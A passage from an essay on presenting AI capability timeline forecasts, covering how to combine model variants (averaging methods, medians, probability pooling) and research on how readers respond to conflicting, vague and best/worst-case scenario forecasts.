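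The AI Futures Project does the same when it assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Suppose that, on this assumption, a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the horizon reaches 1,728 hours by the end of 2028, and a 10% chance if governments do slow development. A reader who puts the chance of a slowdown at 20% gets 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10%, or 50%, and one who puts it at 50% gets 35%. The publisher does not have to predict what governments will do, because each reader supplies that estimate and relies on the publisher for the forecasts about the technology.

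Sometimes analysts would have to invent even the conditional probabilities. Lempert and colleagues call a situation deeply uncertain when decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values by which to rank the options. In those cases they would start from the decision. Analysts run a proposed policy through many scenarios, find the ones in which it does badly, and report how likely those would have to be for another policy to be better. In one of their examples, the best near-term policy for cutting emissions depended mainly on the chances of severe climate damage and of a highly variable climate, so readers only had to judge those two probabilities. Lempert and colleagues admit that this method is subjective too, because somebody has to choose the models, the ranges and the policies to compare. They also accept that ordinary probabilities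 are probably more useful when science can define the problem well or when there are few ways to hedge.

Suppose that preparing now costs £10 million and prevents a £40 million loss if the horizon reaches 1,728 hours before September 2028, but brings no benefit otherwise. Preparing is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of that happening is above 25%. Two forecasters who put the chance at 30% and 60% may not agree on a probability to publish, but they can both sign a statement that it is above 25%.

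## Combining the variants into one number

Readers who see three dates often still need a single date for a budget or a slide, and will work one out themselves if the publisher doesn't. The obvious method is to average the forecasts, which can be done in several ways, and in the running example the results differ by up to seven months.

### Averaging inputs or outputs

The horizon in that example has to double six times, and each doubling takes three, four or seven months, depending on the row. Suppose the three rows are equally likely, only to keep the arithmetic simple.

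| Method | Calculation | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the three horizons month by month | Find when the average reaches 1,728 hours | 21 months | September 2028 |
| Use the median doubling time | 6 × 4 months | 24 months | December 2028 |
| Average the doubling rates | 6 ÷ 0.242 doublings a month | 25 months | January 2029 |
| Average the waits | (18 + 24 + 42) ÷ 3 | 28 months | April 2029 |

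Averaging doubling times gives a different forecast from averaging doubling rates, even though "every four months" and "a quarter of a doubling a month" describe the same growth. The average doubling time is 4.67 months, which gives a wait of 28 months, while the average rate gives a wait of 25. Because the wait is proportional to the doubling time, a forecaster can average the doubling times before running the model or the waits afterwards and get the same answer. The wait is not proportional to the rate, and when a model's output is a curved function of an input, averaging the inputs generally gives a different answer from averaging the outputs. Readers who are told only that "we averaged the parameters" therefore can't tell how the combined number was calculated.

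Averaging the horizons gives the earliest date because growth is exponential. After 21 months the fast row has reached 3,456 hours, while the other two are at about 1,030 and 216, so the fast row makes up nearly three-quarters of the total. By December 2028 the average horizon is almost 3,000 hours, although two of the three rows are at 1,728 hours or below. A chart with a single line for the average horizon would look more alarming than a table of average dates, even though both use the same forecasts.

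The best choice depends on what the reader will do with the number. A company that pays £1 million a month to keep a team waiting for the milestone should use the mean wait, because multiplying it by the monthly cost gives the expected bill, £28 million. But any chance that the milestone never arrives, even 1%, makes the mean infinite, and a long tail makes it depend on guesses about the distant future. Lifland's August 2026 forecast left a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070, and its mean would depend heavily on how Lifland spread out that 10%. Spreading it differently would not change the median, which is a good reason for AI forecasters to publish medians.

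### Median parameters and the median result

Even a median is ambiguous, because it can mean either the median date across a model's Monte Carlo runs or the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median. The AI Futures Project warns that these two dates sometimes differ significantly.

The two dates agree when only one input is uncertain and raising it always moves the date in the same direction. If half of the sampled doubling times are above four months, half of the waits are above 24 months. With two or more uncertain inputs, this no longer has to hold. Suppose that after the horizon reaches 1,728 hours, companies need another 6, 12 or 24 months to put the AI to work, with equal chances and regardless of how long the first stage took. The median first stage is 24 months and the median second stage is 12, so the run with median parameters takes 36 months. The nine equally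 likely combinations are:

| | 6 more months | 12 more months | 24 more months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage takes 18 months | 24 | 30 | 42 |
| First stage takes 24 months | 30 | 36 | 48 |
| First stage takes 42 months | 48 | 54 | 66 |

Five of the totals are longer than 36 months and three are shorter. The median total is 42 months, six months longer than the total from the run with median parameters. Each stage can overrun its median by more than it can undershoot it, so when one stage is slow and the other is quick, the slow one usually adds more time than the quick one saves. Adding more such stages widens the gap between the median total and the run with median parameters.

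The benchmarks-and-gaps model adds up delays like these. A model that only multiplies its inputs can avoid the problem. If the inputs are independent and lognormal, their logarithms are symmetric, so the median of the product equals the product of the medians.

When the AI Futures Model came out, the Guardian, the Washington Post and others compared the AI Futures Project's old mode with the new model's date at median parameters. The mode comes earlier, so part of the delay they reported came from switching statistics. The project accepted some of the blame for the confusion because it had not prominently displayed its new mode or its old medians.

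### Two ways to pool probabilities

Suppose three variants give a 60%, a 30% and a 6% chance that the horizon will reach 1,728 hours before September 2028. The simplest combination is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, P is 96 ÷ 3, or 32%.

The main alternative is to average the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% is odds of 1.5. The formula is

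ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) + w₂ ln(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)) + w₃ ln(p₃ ÷ (1 − p₃)).

The three odds are 1.5, 0.429 and 0.064. Their logarithms are 0.41, −0.85 and −2.75, which average −1.06. That corresponds to odds of 0.345, or a probability of about 26%.

The linear pool is exactly right if one variant is correct, nobody knows which, and each variant's weight is the chance that it is the correct one. This suits rival models, provided the publisher can justify any weights. Averaging log-odds makes more sense when several people have looked at much the same evidence and each has misjudged it somewhat. It assumes that their mistakes are as likely to multiply the odds by some factor as to divide them by the same factor.

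The log-odds average is much more sensitive to probabilities near zero than the linear pool. If the lowest variant changes from 6% to 0.6%, the linear pool drops only from 32% to 30%, while the log-odds figure drops from 26% to 14%. If it changes to zero, the log-odds figure becomes zero too, whatever the other two variants give, short of 100%. That would be reasonable if the forecaster behind the zero had decisive information, but more often a model produces a probability near zero because it leaves something out. The problem is most extreme in the rows of the running example, where each row is a single calculation with no uncertainty and so puts either 100% or 0% on the event. The linear pool of the three is 33%, but the log-odds average is undefined because it would require adding plus infinity to minus infinity.

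With linear pooling, the probabilities for separate periods also add up to the probability for the combined period. Suppose the same three variants put 20%, 30% and 14% on the milestone arriving in the year after September 2028, and therefore 80%, 60% and 20% on it arriving before September 2029. Linear pooling gives 32% for the period before September 2028, 21% for the following year and 53% for the two together. Averaging the log-odds for each period separately gives 26% and 21%, which add up to about 46%, but averaging them for the combined period gives 53%. A publisher who uses log-odds has to decide which probabilities to pool and calculate the rest from those.

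The linear pool is usually the better default for AI variants that differ in their models or parameter values. It still gives a usable forecast when one variant is certain and wrong, and readers can check it without a calculator. Averaging log-odds is better suited to forecasters who have each already allowed for what the model leaves out.

### When the variants share their evidence

If every variant gives 60%, both methods return 60%, which is right only if the variants rest on the same evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds an independent piece of evidence that raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, so each reports 60%. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by 1.5 twice, to 2.25, and report 69%. If the two had instead started at 80% and independent evidence had lowered each to 60%, the combined figure would be 36%. The right combined figure therefore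 depends on where the forecasters started and how much their evidence overlaps.

AI forecasts draw on much of the same evidence, so averaging Kokotajlo's and Lifland's probabilities, for example, is much closer to correct than treating them as separate evidence. But equal weights can still count the same evidence too often. If a publisher adds a fourth variant that is a near-copy of the 60% one, the linear pool rises from 32% to 39% even though the copy adds almost no new evidence. A simple precaution is to group variants that share a model, pool within each group, and then pool the group results.

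The benefit of adding variants also shrinks quickly. If n equally accurate forecasts have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as informative as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.7, ten forecasts are only as informative as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that figure above 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43. Adding one model with different weaknesses would help more than adding eight more versions of the same model.

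Readers are poorly placed to make this correction. According to Strueder and Windschitl, earlier research suggests that people who combine forecasts are often insensitive to whether the advisers are independent. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009), in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, argue that people may even undervalue independent opinions because they conflict, and trust a consensus that exists only because the opinions were not independent. In the four studies behind *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?*, people also rated larger groups as more accurate than smaller ones, so an "average of ten models" may impress readers even if the ten are nearly identical.

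In eight studies with 7,334 participants, reported in *Combining Probability Forecasts*, Mislavsky and Gaertig (2022) found that people tend to average numeric forecasts but are more likely to add up verbal ones, reaching a conclusion more extreme than any single forecast. *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen et al., 2022) describes one of the tasks. When two advisers each gave some imaginary stocks a 60–69% chance of rising, most people concluded that 60–69% was the right forecast. When both advisers called a rise "rather likely", many people decided that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Similarly, two forecasts of "rather unlikely" became "quite unlikely".

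Adding up is correct when the advisers have independent evidence, and averaging is correct when they don't, whether the forecasts are in words or numbers. If three co-authors share a model and all write "likely", readers could end up more confident than any of the three. If they all write "65%", readers will probably stay near 65%, which is about right for such closely related forecasts.

### Why readers choose instead of averaging

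Averaging improves estimates because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two forecasters expect waits of 24 and 42 months and the true wait turns out to be 30. Their errors are 6 and 12 months, or 9 on average, but the average of their forecasts is 33 months, which is wrong by only 3. If the true wait is 48 months, both forecasts are too low and nothing cancels. Their errors of 24 and 6 months average 15, and the average forecast is also wrong by 15. So the average forecast's error is never larger than the forecasters' average error, and it is smaller whenever the forecasts fall on both sides of the truth, which psychologists call bracketing.

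In the four experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (Larrick and Soll, 2006), many participants mistakenly believed that the average of two people's estimates would be no more accurate than the average person's estimate. The mistake became less common when the estimates fell on opposite sides of the truth more often, or when the experimenters made this easier to see.

Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2012), in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, asked 96 American adults about a committee that forecasts attendance at films. Its five members were off by an average of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people per film. Sixty-seven of the adults said the average of the five forecasts would be off by 30. That would be correct only if, on every film, all five members erred in the same direction.

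People who expect averaging to give mediocre results look for an expert instead. In a 2009 experiment by Soll and Larrick, people made their own estimate and then saw someone else's. They kept their own 36.1% of the time and switched to the other person's 10.0% of the time. They settled near the midpoint, moving 40–60% of the way, only 17.5% of the time. Studies of this kind typically report that people move about 30% of the way towards advice, but much of that average comes from combining people who don't move with people who move all the way, rather than from everyone compromising cautiously.

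Relying on one expert would be sensible if people could pick the right one, but they rarely can. Mannes and colleagues give the example of the economist Sung Won Sohn, who was the most accurate of roughly 50 forecasters in a Wall Street Journal panel in the second half of 2005. In the next six months, his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation. Readers who rely only on whichever AI forecaster was right last year take the same risk, with far fewer past forecasts to go on.

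A compromise is to rank forecasters by past accuracy and average the forecasts of the top few. Mannes and colleagues tested this with the top three to six, using estimates from nearly 1,400 people in laboratory studies and about 28,000 economic forecasts made between 1969 and 2009. The small-group averages consistently beat the top-ranked individual and did at least as well as the average of everyone. People also preferred this method to averaging everyone, perhaps because it still lets them favour experts. However, it requires track records, which most AI timeline forecasters lack.

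Readers who have no date of their own in mind are more likely to average the variants. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimate but averaged when combining other people's estimates, even though they had received identical feedback about everyone's accuracy. *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* gave people with an estimate of their own sets of two, four or eight opinions, and found that they tended to discount opinions far from their own but still gained substantially from the advice. An AI researcher who already expects the milestone in 2028 may therefore give little weight to a variant that puts it in 2035, while a newcomer may give it full weight.

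### Conflicting forecasts and vague ones

Three precise dates look like a disagreement, and people generally dislike disagreement between experts more than they dislike vagueness. Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, compared two equally believable sources that contradicted each other with two that agreed on something vaguer, keeping the total information equivalent. Across three studies, people generally preferred the vague sources and found the conflicting ones less credible. When the outcome was bad, however, they were nearly evenly split between the two.

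How much people mind conflicting estimates also depends on whether they see them beside vague ones. Estimates conflict when one source puts a procedure's chance of success at 25% and another at 75%, and they are vague when both sources give a range of 25–75%. In *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, people choosing between a small certain reward and a larger uncertain one treated conflict and vagueness alike. When they chose between a conflicting lottery and an equivalent vague one, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. A reader who sees only one forecast, with its three separate dates, may therefore not mind the disagreement much, but it becomes a disadvantage when a rival forecast presents the same uncertainty as a range.

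The study closest to the situation of a publisher with several variants used climate projections. Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, showed 130 students pairs of expert forecasts of how much the sea would rise at ports in southern California over 50 years. Each student saw three pairs, all centred on 25 inches and covering 10 to 40:

| Pair | Expert A | Expert B |
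|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 10 inches | 40 inches |
| Vague | 10–40 inches | 10–40 inches |
| Both | 10–25 inches | 25–40 inches |

The students' best estimates were similar for all three pairs, but their ranges differed. Given the vague pair, they typically repeated the experts' range almost exactly. Given the pair that was both conflicting and vague, they narrowed it by about a third, perhaps because they focused on 25 inches, the one value both experts accepted. They were most confident with the vague pair and least confident with the conflicting pair. They could also buy insurance against being wrong, and demand for it was slightly but detectably higher with the conflicting pair than with the vague pair. With the conflicting pair, 9% bid high enough to be sure of getting it and 6% effectively refused it, compared with 5% and 12% for the vague pair.

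Benjamin and Budescu also varied whether the two forecasts came from the same climate model or different ones, and whether the experts had started their models from the same conditions. Neither significantly affected anything they measured. The students had read an explanation of why climate models differ, but they still responded only to the numbers. To judge how much weight to give agreement between two AI forecasts, readers need to consider whether the forecasts came from different models or from two parameterizations of one model.

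A second study with 937 people, mostly from a national online panel, replaced the third pair with 30 different pairs of ranges. People rated overlapping or nested ranges much like agreement, and rated ranges that only touched or were separate much like outright conflict. They estimated less sea-level rise than the experts' average, especially when the experts disagreed. The insurance result did not recur, so the effect on what people say about forecasts is better established than the effect on what they do.

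Kokotajlo's median of "November 2027" lies inside Lifland's 80% range, but these results suggest that readers will think it contradicts Lifland's "January 2030". Printing each author's range beside the median would show the overlap and probably make both forecasts more credible. A publisher shouldn't replace a real disagreement with one vague range just because readers find it more comfortable, since readers can use the disagreement to see which assumptions to examine.

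### What moved the climate negotiators

Most of this evidence comes from students and online panels. In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues tested people who used forecasts in their jobs. They interviewed 217 policymakers at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, and eight were heads of delegations.

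Each policymaker first gave the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C or above 4°C if countries kept their pledges. The interviewers then showed them one possible emissions path and a chart of the warming that 30 climate models projected for it, and asked for the four probabilities again, assuming that path. Each person saw one of three charts, chosen at random. All three had a box covering the middle 90% of the projections, with a line at the mean. The first had nothing else, the second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third added a dot for every model.

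The policymakers' existing views influenced their answers more than the forecasts did. About 19% adopted the models' probabilities almost exactly, and 18% did not change their answers. On average, the distance between a policymaker's probabilities and the models' fell by about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32. Some caution was reasonable, because a policymaker might know of disputes about the models. But the negotiators moved less than the other policymakers, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their countries' positions.

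The chart with a dot for every model worked best. Bosetti and colleagues report in their supplementary results that, compared with the plain box, it made policymakers about 16 percentage points more likely to move a given probability towards the models. The advantage did not extend to warming above 4°C, and it was not statistically significant when they measured the total distance across all four ranges. They repeated the experiment with 113 business students who were preparing to play negotiators in a simulation. The students moved further towards the models than the real negotiators had, and the type of chart made no difference.

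The study is moderate evidence that experienced readers trust a summary more when they can see what went into it. It doesn't show that they would do better with the individual forecasts alone, since every chart included the box and the mean. Only 18% of the policymakers gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the rest. This is another reason not to leave the arithmetic to readers.

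### When the publisher should do the combining

A publisher should combine variants when they forecast the same event under the same conditions and the publisher knows more than readers about how they overlap. This is usually the case when the publisher has run one model with several sets of parameter values. Readers would otherwise have to guess which variants share data or code, and the experiments suggest that they would ignore the overlap or pick a favourite variant.

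Combining variants is a mistake when they depend on a choice that the reader or someone else has yet to make. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs the separate 60% and 10% chances from the earlier example, not their average. A publisher also should not average one author's mode with another's median, or a model's raw output with an all-things-considered forecast, because these are answers to different questions.

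The publisher should show the original figures and the method beside the combined number. The linear pool of 32% and the log-odds figure of 26% are both above the 25% chance needed to justify spending £10 million on preparation in the earlier example. If preparation cost £12 million, the chance would have to be above 30%, and the decision would depend on which formula the publisher had used.

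## Presenting an optimistic version beside a pessimistic one

Publishers who let readers combine forecasts themselves often show an optimistic case beside a pessimistic one. *Scenario forecasting*, from an OTexts forecasting textbook, describes presenting best, middle and worst cases as common practice and notes that each may be unlikely. *AI 2027* applied the same idea in a long story with two endings. Publishers hope that a pair of cases will make readers see how uncertain the future is and trust any single number less. In experiments, showing both cases has made scientists seem more trustworthy but has also made people's own forecasts worse.

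### A pair that made forecasts worse

Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental*, tested pairs of these scenarios on 68 business students completing a forecasting course at Bilkent University in Turkey. Each student saw charts of weekly demand for six phones and tablets over the past 20 weeks. For each product, they forecast demand in week 21, gave the probability that actual demand would be within 5% of that forecast, and decided how many units to make, given that the company could make 750 units in all.

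The researchers generated each week's demand by adding random noise to a base of 125 units. The noise had a standard deviation of 12.5 units for three products and 25 for the other three. Any apparent trend was therefore due to chance, and the best forecast for week 21 was 125 units for every product.

One group saw only the charts. The other two also read a pair of short stories about each product, headed "Scenario A" and "Scenario B". For one phone, the optimistic story mentioned good reviews and a favourable economy, and the pessimistic one described a dispute with the supplier of a key part. One group's stories used mild wording, such as "slightly higher" or "somewhat lower" demand, and the other group's were much more emphatic.

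| | Charts only | Mild pair | Strong pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23 | 23 | 22 |
| Average forecast error (units) | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Expected total sales (units) | 665 | 628 | 643 |
| Average chance of meeting demand | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |

The scenarios increased the average error by about 40%, while the strength of the wording made no significant difference. Ordinary forecasting software, using the same charts, had an average error of 10.7. The students with scenarios also made worse production decisions. Goodwin and colleagues recalculated the orders using the software's forecasts instead of the students', and made every plan use the full 750 units. The groups then no longer differed significantly, so the scenarios had mainly harmed the forecasts.

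The pairs did not reduce overconfidence either. The researchers used each student's stated probability to work out how much variation in demand the student implicitly expected. Students who saw only the charts implied a standard deviation of about 5 units for both the steady products and the noisy ones, far below the true 12.5 and 25, and students with scenarios did no better. *Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, a later set of conference slides by Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), lists reduced overconfidence among this study's findings, but the original paper reports no such effect.

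People who extend a chart by eye tend to give its latest value too much weight, and the scenarios did harm by making the students do this even more. Demand for one phone fell from 123 to 99 in the final week. According to the equation that Goodwin and colleagues fitted to the students' answers, a typical student without scenarios would forecast about 99, treating the random drop as the new level, while one with scenarios would forecast about 92, expecting a further fall.

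Goodwin and colleagues infer that students paid attention to the scenario that matched the latest movement and discounted the other. They did not measure attention directly, and the students may have been reasoning sensibly. Someone who has read that a supplier dispute may cut demand, and then sees demand fall, has some reason to suspect that the dispute has started to affect it. That suspicion was mistaken here only because the numbers were random. On either explanation, the scenarios gave students a reason to see meaning in noise. The experiment had no group that saw a single scenario, so it doesn't show whether two scenarios are worse than one.

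The students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in constructing forecasts. A publisher who asks readers whether they found the two cases helpful will therefore learn little about whether the cases helped.

### How each case changes the other

*Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), a second study by some of the same researchers, reports two experiments. People forecast product demand and a stock market index on the assumption that a given scenario would come true. Some saw only that scenario, while others also saw its opposite. Seeing the opposite made people's forecasts more extreme, higher for the best case and lower for the worst. It also made them more confident in those forecasts.

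Psychologists call this a contrast effect. Readers may learn something about one scenario from the other, even though each describes a separate possible world and, in principle, what would happen in one shouldn't depend on whether the reader has heard of the other. "Strong sales" is vague, and a pessimistic scenario beside it gives readers some idea of how wide a range of outcomes the writer had in mind.

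The two studies' findings are compatible because they asked different questions. Students predicting what would happen leaned towards one case, while people estimating what would happen if each case came true gave estimates that were further apart. A planner who builds a range from these conditional estimates will get a wider range than one who judges each case alone. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, that could be an improvement, but only if the extra width matches the real uncertainty.

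The contrast effect is likely to matter most for details that an AI forecast leaves out. In the running example, each row of the table gives the date when the horizon reaches 1,728 hours, so readers don't have to estimate it. But the table doesn't cover what happens to jobs, wages or security in each case, and readers who work this out for themselves may exaggerate the difference between the cases.

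Comparing cases can also improve judgement, but under conditions that AI forecasts often don't meet. In an online experiment reported in *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) told people that a computer had picked one of two bags of coloured balls and would draw a ball from it. Some people saw the ball's colour before judging which bag it came from. Others judged in advance what one colour would mean, or what each of the two colours would mean. The average error was more than 50% larger when people reasoned about a single hypothetical colour than when they had seen the ball. Considering both colours together removed this extra error when the colours were equally informative, but didn't reduce it when they weren't.

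Suppose a ball is drawn from one of two bags, where bag A is 80% blue and bag B is 20% blue. A blue ball raises the chance that it came from bag A from 50% to 80%, and an orange ball lowers it to 20%, so both colors shift the chance by the same amount. If bag A is 90% blue and bag B is 50% blue, a blue ball raises the chance only to 64%, while an orange one lowers it to 17%. People tended to answer the second kind of problem as if it were the first. The running example is similarly lopsided, because the fast row is six months earlier than the middle row and the slow row is 18 months later. A reader who assumes that "fast" and "slow" are equally far from the middle will underestimate how late the slow case is.

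### Evidence in favour of pairs

Other research by members of the same group is more favorable to scenarios. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice* (2013), Önkal, Sayim and Gönül found that optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could work as forecasting advice for both individuals and groups, and that people who had scenarios made smaller adjustments to the forecasts they were given.

Smaller adjustments help only if the original forecast was good, which may explain why the 2013 results look better than those from Bilkent. When people start with a sound forecast, scenarios may explain it and discourage them from meddling with it. The Bilkent students had no such forecast and had to turn the stories into numbers themselves. Scenarios also made people more confident in the 2013 study and in a 1987 study by Steven Schnaars and Martin Topol, though accuracy did not improve in the 1987 study.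 *Why/when can scenarios be harmful for judgmental demand forecasts* (2020) calls the evidence for the common belief that scenarios help forecasters "only circumstantial".

The evidence on trust is stronger. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) gave a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction about sea levels over the next 100 years. One group read only the best guess, a rise of about 4 feet. A second group also read a worst case, and a third read both a worst case of 7 feet and a best case of 1 foot.

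According to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), the share of people reporting high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher when they saw the best and worst cases with the best guess than when they saw the best guess alone. Adding only the worst case did not produce the same benefit. Howe and colleagues attribute this to people trusting uncertainty more when it has limits on both sides. The best case didn't make people complacent, since according to Howe's *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, a short account of the study, readers who saw the full range considered sea-level rise a more serious problem than those who saw only the best guess.

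The benefit disappeared among the half of respondents who also read that storm surges could make the damage worse "in unpredictable ways". The share reporting high trust was 4.9 points lower in this group than among people who had read only the best guess. The pattern held across education levels and political parties.

AI forecasts contain many caveats like the one about storm surges, such as the possibility that a model has undiscovered mistakes. Howe suggests that scientists could emphasize uncertainty with predictable limits. But a forecaster who left out uncertainty without such limits would gain trust by misleading people. It is better to estimate the effect of what the model omits and widen the published range, as Lifland did for the Automated Coder. The remaining caveats can then be short and specific.

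People tend to find conflicting experts less credible, as in Smithson's studies, so it also matters whether the two cases look like one team's range or a disagreement between experts. A single team that publishes an early and a late date should say that it considers both possible. Otherwise readers may assume that two factions wrote them.

### Which case readers believe

Readers with a stake in the outcome may ignore one of the cases. Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues (2000), in *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios*, asked Canadian students when they would finish their own assignments. In the first experiment, each student wrote a best-case, worst-case or realistic scenario, then predicted when they would actually finish. The worst-case scenarios implied finishing about 0.7 days after the deadline, but the students who wrote them predicted finishing 1.4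 days before it, much like the other students. On average, the students finished almost exactly at the deadline.

Writing both a best case and a worst case didn't help students' predictions. In the third experiment, 99 students either wrote both cases or wrote no scenario. Among those who wrote them, final predictions followed the best cases and were nearly unrelated to the worst cases, although the worst cases were more accurate. In a fourth experiment, on tax returns, students who wrote a plausible pessimistic scenario were no more cautious than those who wrote an implausible one. This ruled out the simplest explanation, that students ignored the bad scenarios because the scenarios were far-fetched.

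Newby-Clark and colleagues then gave the tax scenarios to 98 other students, who each read one and predicted when its writer would send in the return. Those who read a pessimistic scenario took it seriously and predicted a date 6.4 days before the deadline, while those who read an optimistic one predicted a date 21.6 days before it. The writers finished about 12 days before the deadline, so the readers believed both kinds of scenario too readily, even though they knew from the instructions that the writer had been told to be optimistic or pessimistic.

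The difference probably has to do with motivation, as Newby-Clark and colleagues argue, though the outsiders also knew less about the writers' plans. Most readers of an AI forecast are outsiders and are likely to be swayed by whichever case they see. An AI company's managers, reading a scenario in which their safety work falls behind schedule, are more like the students with assignments, because they have a stake in the outcome and believe they can control it. A pessimistic case may therefore have little effect on them.

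The psychologist Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people also read a plain range selectively, favouring the end that suits their beliefs. By that logic, someone who expects AI progress to stall will treat the late date as the real forecast, while someone who expects an imminent breakthrough will favour the early date. Other research suggests that people generally lean towards the worse end. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions*, a review of research on communicating risks, describes a study by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which people considered the upper limit of a range of risk estimates the most reliable.

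Readers' beliefs don't always distort how they interpret uncertainty in this way. In British experiments on topics that included global warming and immigration, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* found little evidence that people's prior attitudes changed how they responded to uncertainty. But those experiments covered facts and present-day figures. A forecast of AI in 2030 leaves much more room for wishful or fearful interpretation, because nobody can look up the answer.

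### Anchoring and order

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little from it. The number can be irrelevant, like the last three digits of the reader's phone number, which Chapman and Johnson (1999) use to introduce the subject. People asked for a high and a low figure may give a narrow range because they start from their best guess and stay too close to it. Anchoring could also make the first case in a pair influence readers more than the second.

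The limited evidence shows little effect of which case comes first. Newby-Clark and colleagues varied which case students wrote first. Students who began with the best case predicted finishing 1.95 days before the deadline, and those who began with the worst case predicted 1.17. The difference is in the direction expected from anchoring, but with about 33 students in each group it was not statistically significant. In an earlier study, Stephen Byram asked people for an optimistic or a pessimistic prediction before their real one and found no effect. Participants in both studies were predicting their own tasks, and people who plan their own work tend to ignore the pessimistic case regardless of order.

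Financial analysts show a different order effect, in which the first item pushes their judgement of the second away from it. *Contrast Effects and Analyst Forecasts* examined how analysts revised their forecasts when two companies they covered announced earnings on consecutive days. The analysts judged the second company's news partly by contrast with the first's, especially if the first was a big surprise. Less experienced or less skilled analysts accounted for most of the effect. Anchoring would pull a reader's view of the second case towards the first, and contrast would push it away, so nobody can predict the effect of order from theory alone.

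### From phone sales to AI policy

The Bilkent students had to forecast a number for next week from a noisy chart and two stories without numbers. A policy adviser reading an AI forecast is usually given a date for each case and has to decide what to do about it. The 40% increase in error therefore does not measure how badly an adviser would misjudge an AI timeline.

The students' mistake also depended on demand having no trend. AI capability does have one, and the latest measurement may be the first sign of real change. Readers who moved towards a faster case when METR's measured doubling time shortened were responding to evidence. But single measurements are still noisy, as the wide confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate from early 2026 shows. An adviser who reads a fast and a slow case in the week of an impressive AI release could easily lean too far towards the fast one, and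 a disappointing release could have the opposite effect. This tendency to lean towards the case that matches the latest news is the Bilkent finding most likely to carry over to AI forecasts, though nobody has shown that it does.

If the results for analysts are a guide, expertise may protect some readers. But analysts get feedback every quarter, while few policy advisers have ever seen whether a long-range AI forecast came true. Advisers may also have stronger opinions about AI than students have about imaginary phones, and so be more likely to read selectively. Many will hear about only one of the cases, from a colleague or a newspaper, and may believe it too readily, as outsiders did when they read a single tax scenario.

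### Writing the two cases

Readers may anchor on the first number, so it should be the best-supported one. If there is a central case, the publisher can put it first and the two extremes after it, as in the sea-level statement that increased trust. Without a central case, date order is a reasonable choice that doesn't imply a preference. Both extremes should be in the same sentence, so that someone who quotes one is likely to quote the other.

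The two cases should be equally detailed and equally forceful. In the 2020 slides, Önkal and colleagues describe an experiment in which 118 people each read either optimistic or pessimistic scenarios beside a model's forecasts. Both the outlook and the strength of the wording significantly affected their own forecasts. A practical method is to answer the same list of questions in both cases. For AI, the list might cover how fast capability grows, how much companies spend, what governments do and what happens to employment. Answering the employment question in both cases also gives readers less room to exaggerate either one because of its contrast with the other.

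Each case should state its main assumption and what readers would expect to see if it were true. In the running example, the horizon starts at 27 hours and grows for six months, reaching 108 hours in June 2027 if it doubles every three months, or about 49 hours if it doubles every seven. These figures differ by a factor of 2.2, which is small compared with the uncertainty in a single measurement like the one from early 2026. By June 2028, they would be 1,728 and about 160 hours, nearly 11 times apart. Publishing these figures gives readers a reason not to switch cases after every new model.

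Teams that use a forecast can also have one group work from the optimistic case and another from the pessimistic one before anyone makes a decision, as Goodwin and colleagues suggest. This stops people from dismissing the case they like less, and the contrast effect can't arise while each group sees only one case. Each group will probably believe its own case too readily, but the two groups' errors may cancel out. The outsiders who read the tax scenarios were too optimistic or too pessimistic depending on which kind they had read, yet their average prediction was 13.2 days before the deadline, close to the actual 12.1. The actual figure fell between the two kinds of scenario, which were set 28 days before the deadline and on the deadline itself.

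## Drawing the variants and testing the chart on readers

A publisher can draw several forecasts on one chart as separate lines, which researchers call a multiple forecast visualization, or summarize them with a shaded band. A band is tidier, but it can hide how the forecasts are distributed. Suppose half of a group of forecasters expect the time horizon in the running example to double every three months, reaching 1,728 hours in June 2028, and the other half expect it to double every seven months, reaching about 160 hours. On a logarithmic axis, a line through the middle of a band covering both forecasts would be at about 530 hours, which none of the forecasters expects.

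### Bands against separate lines

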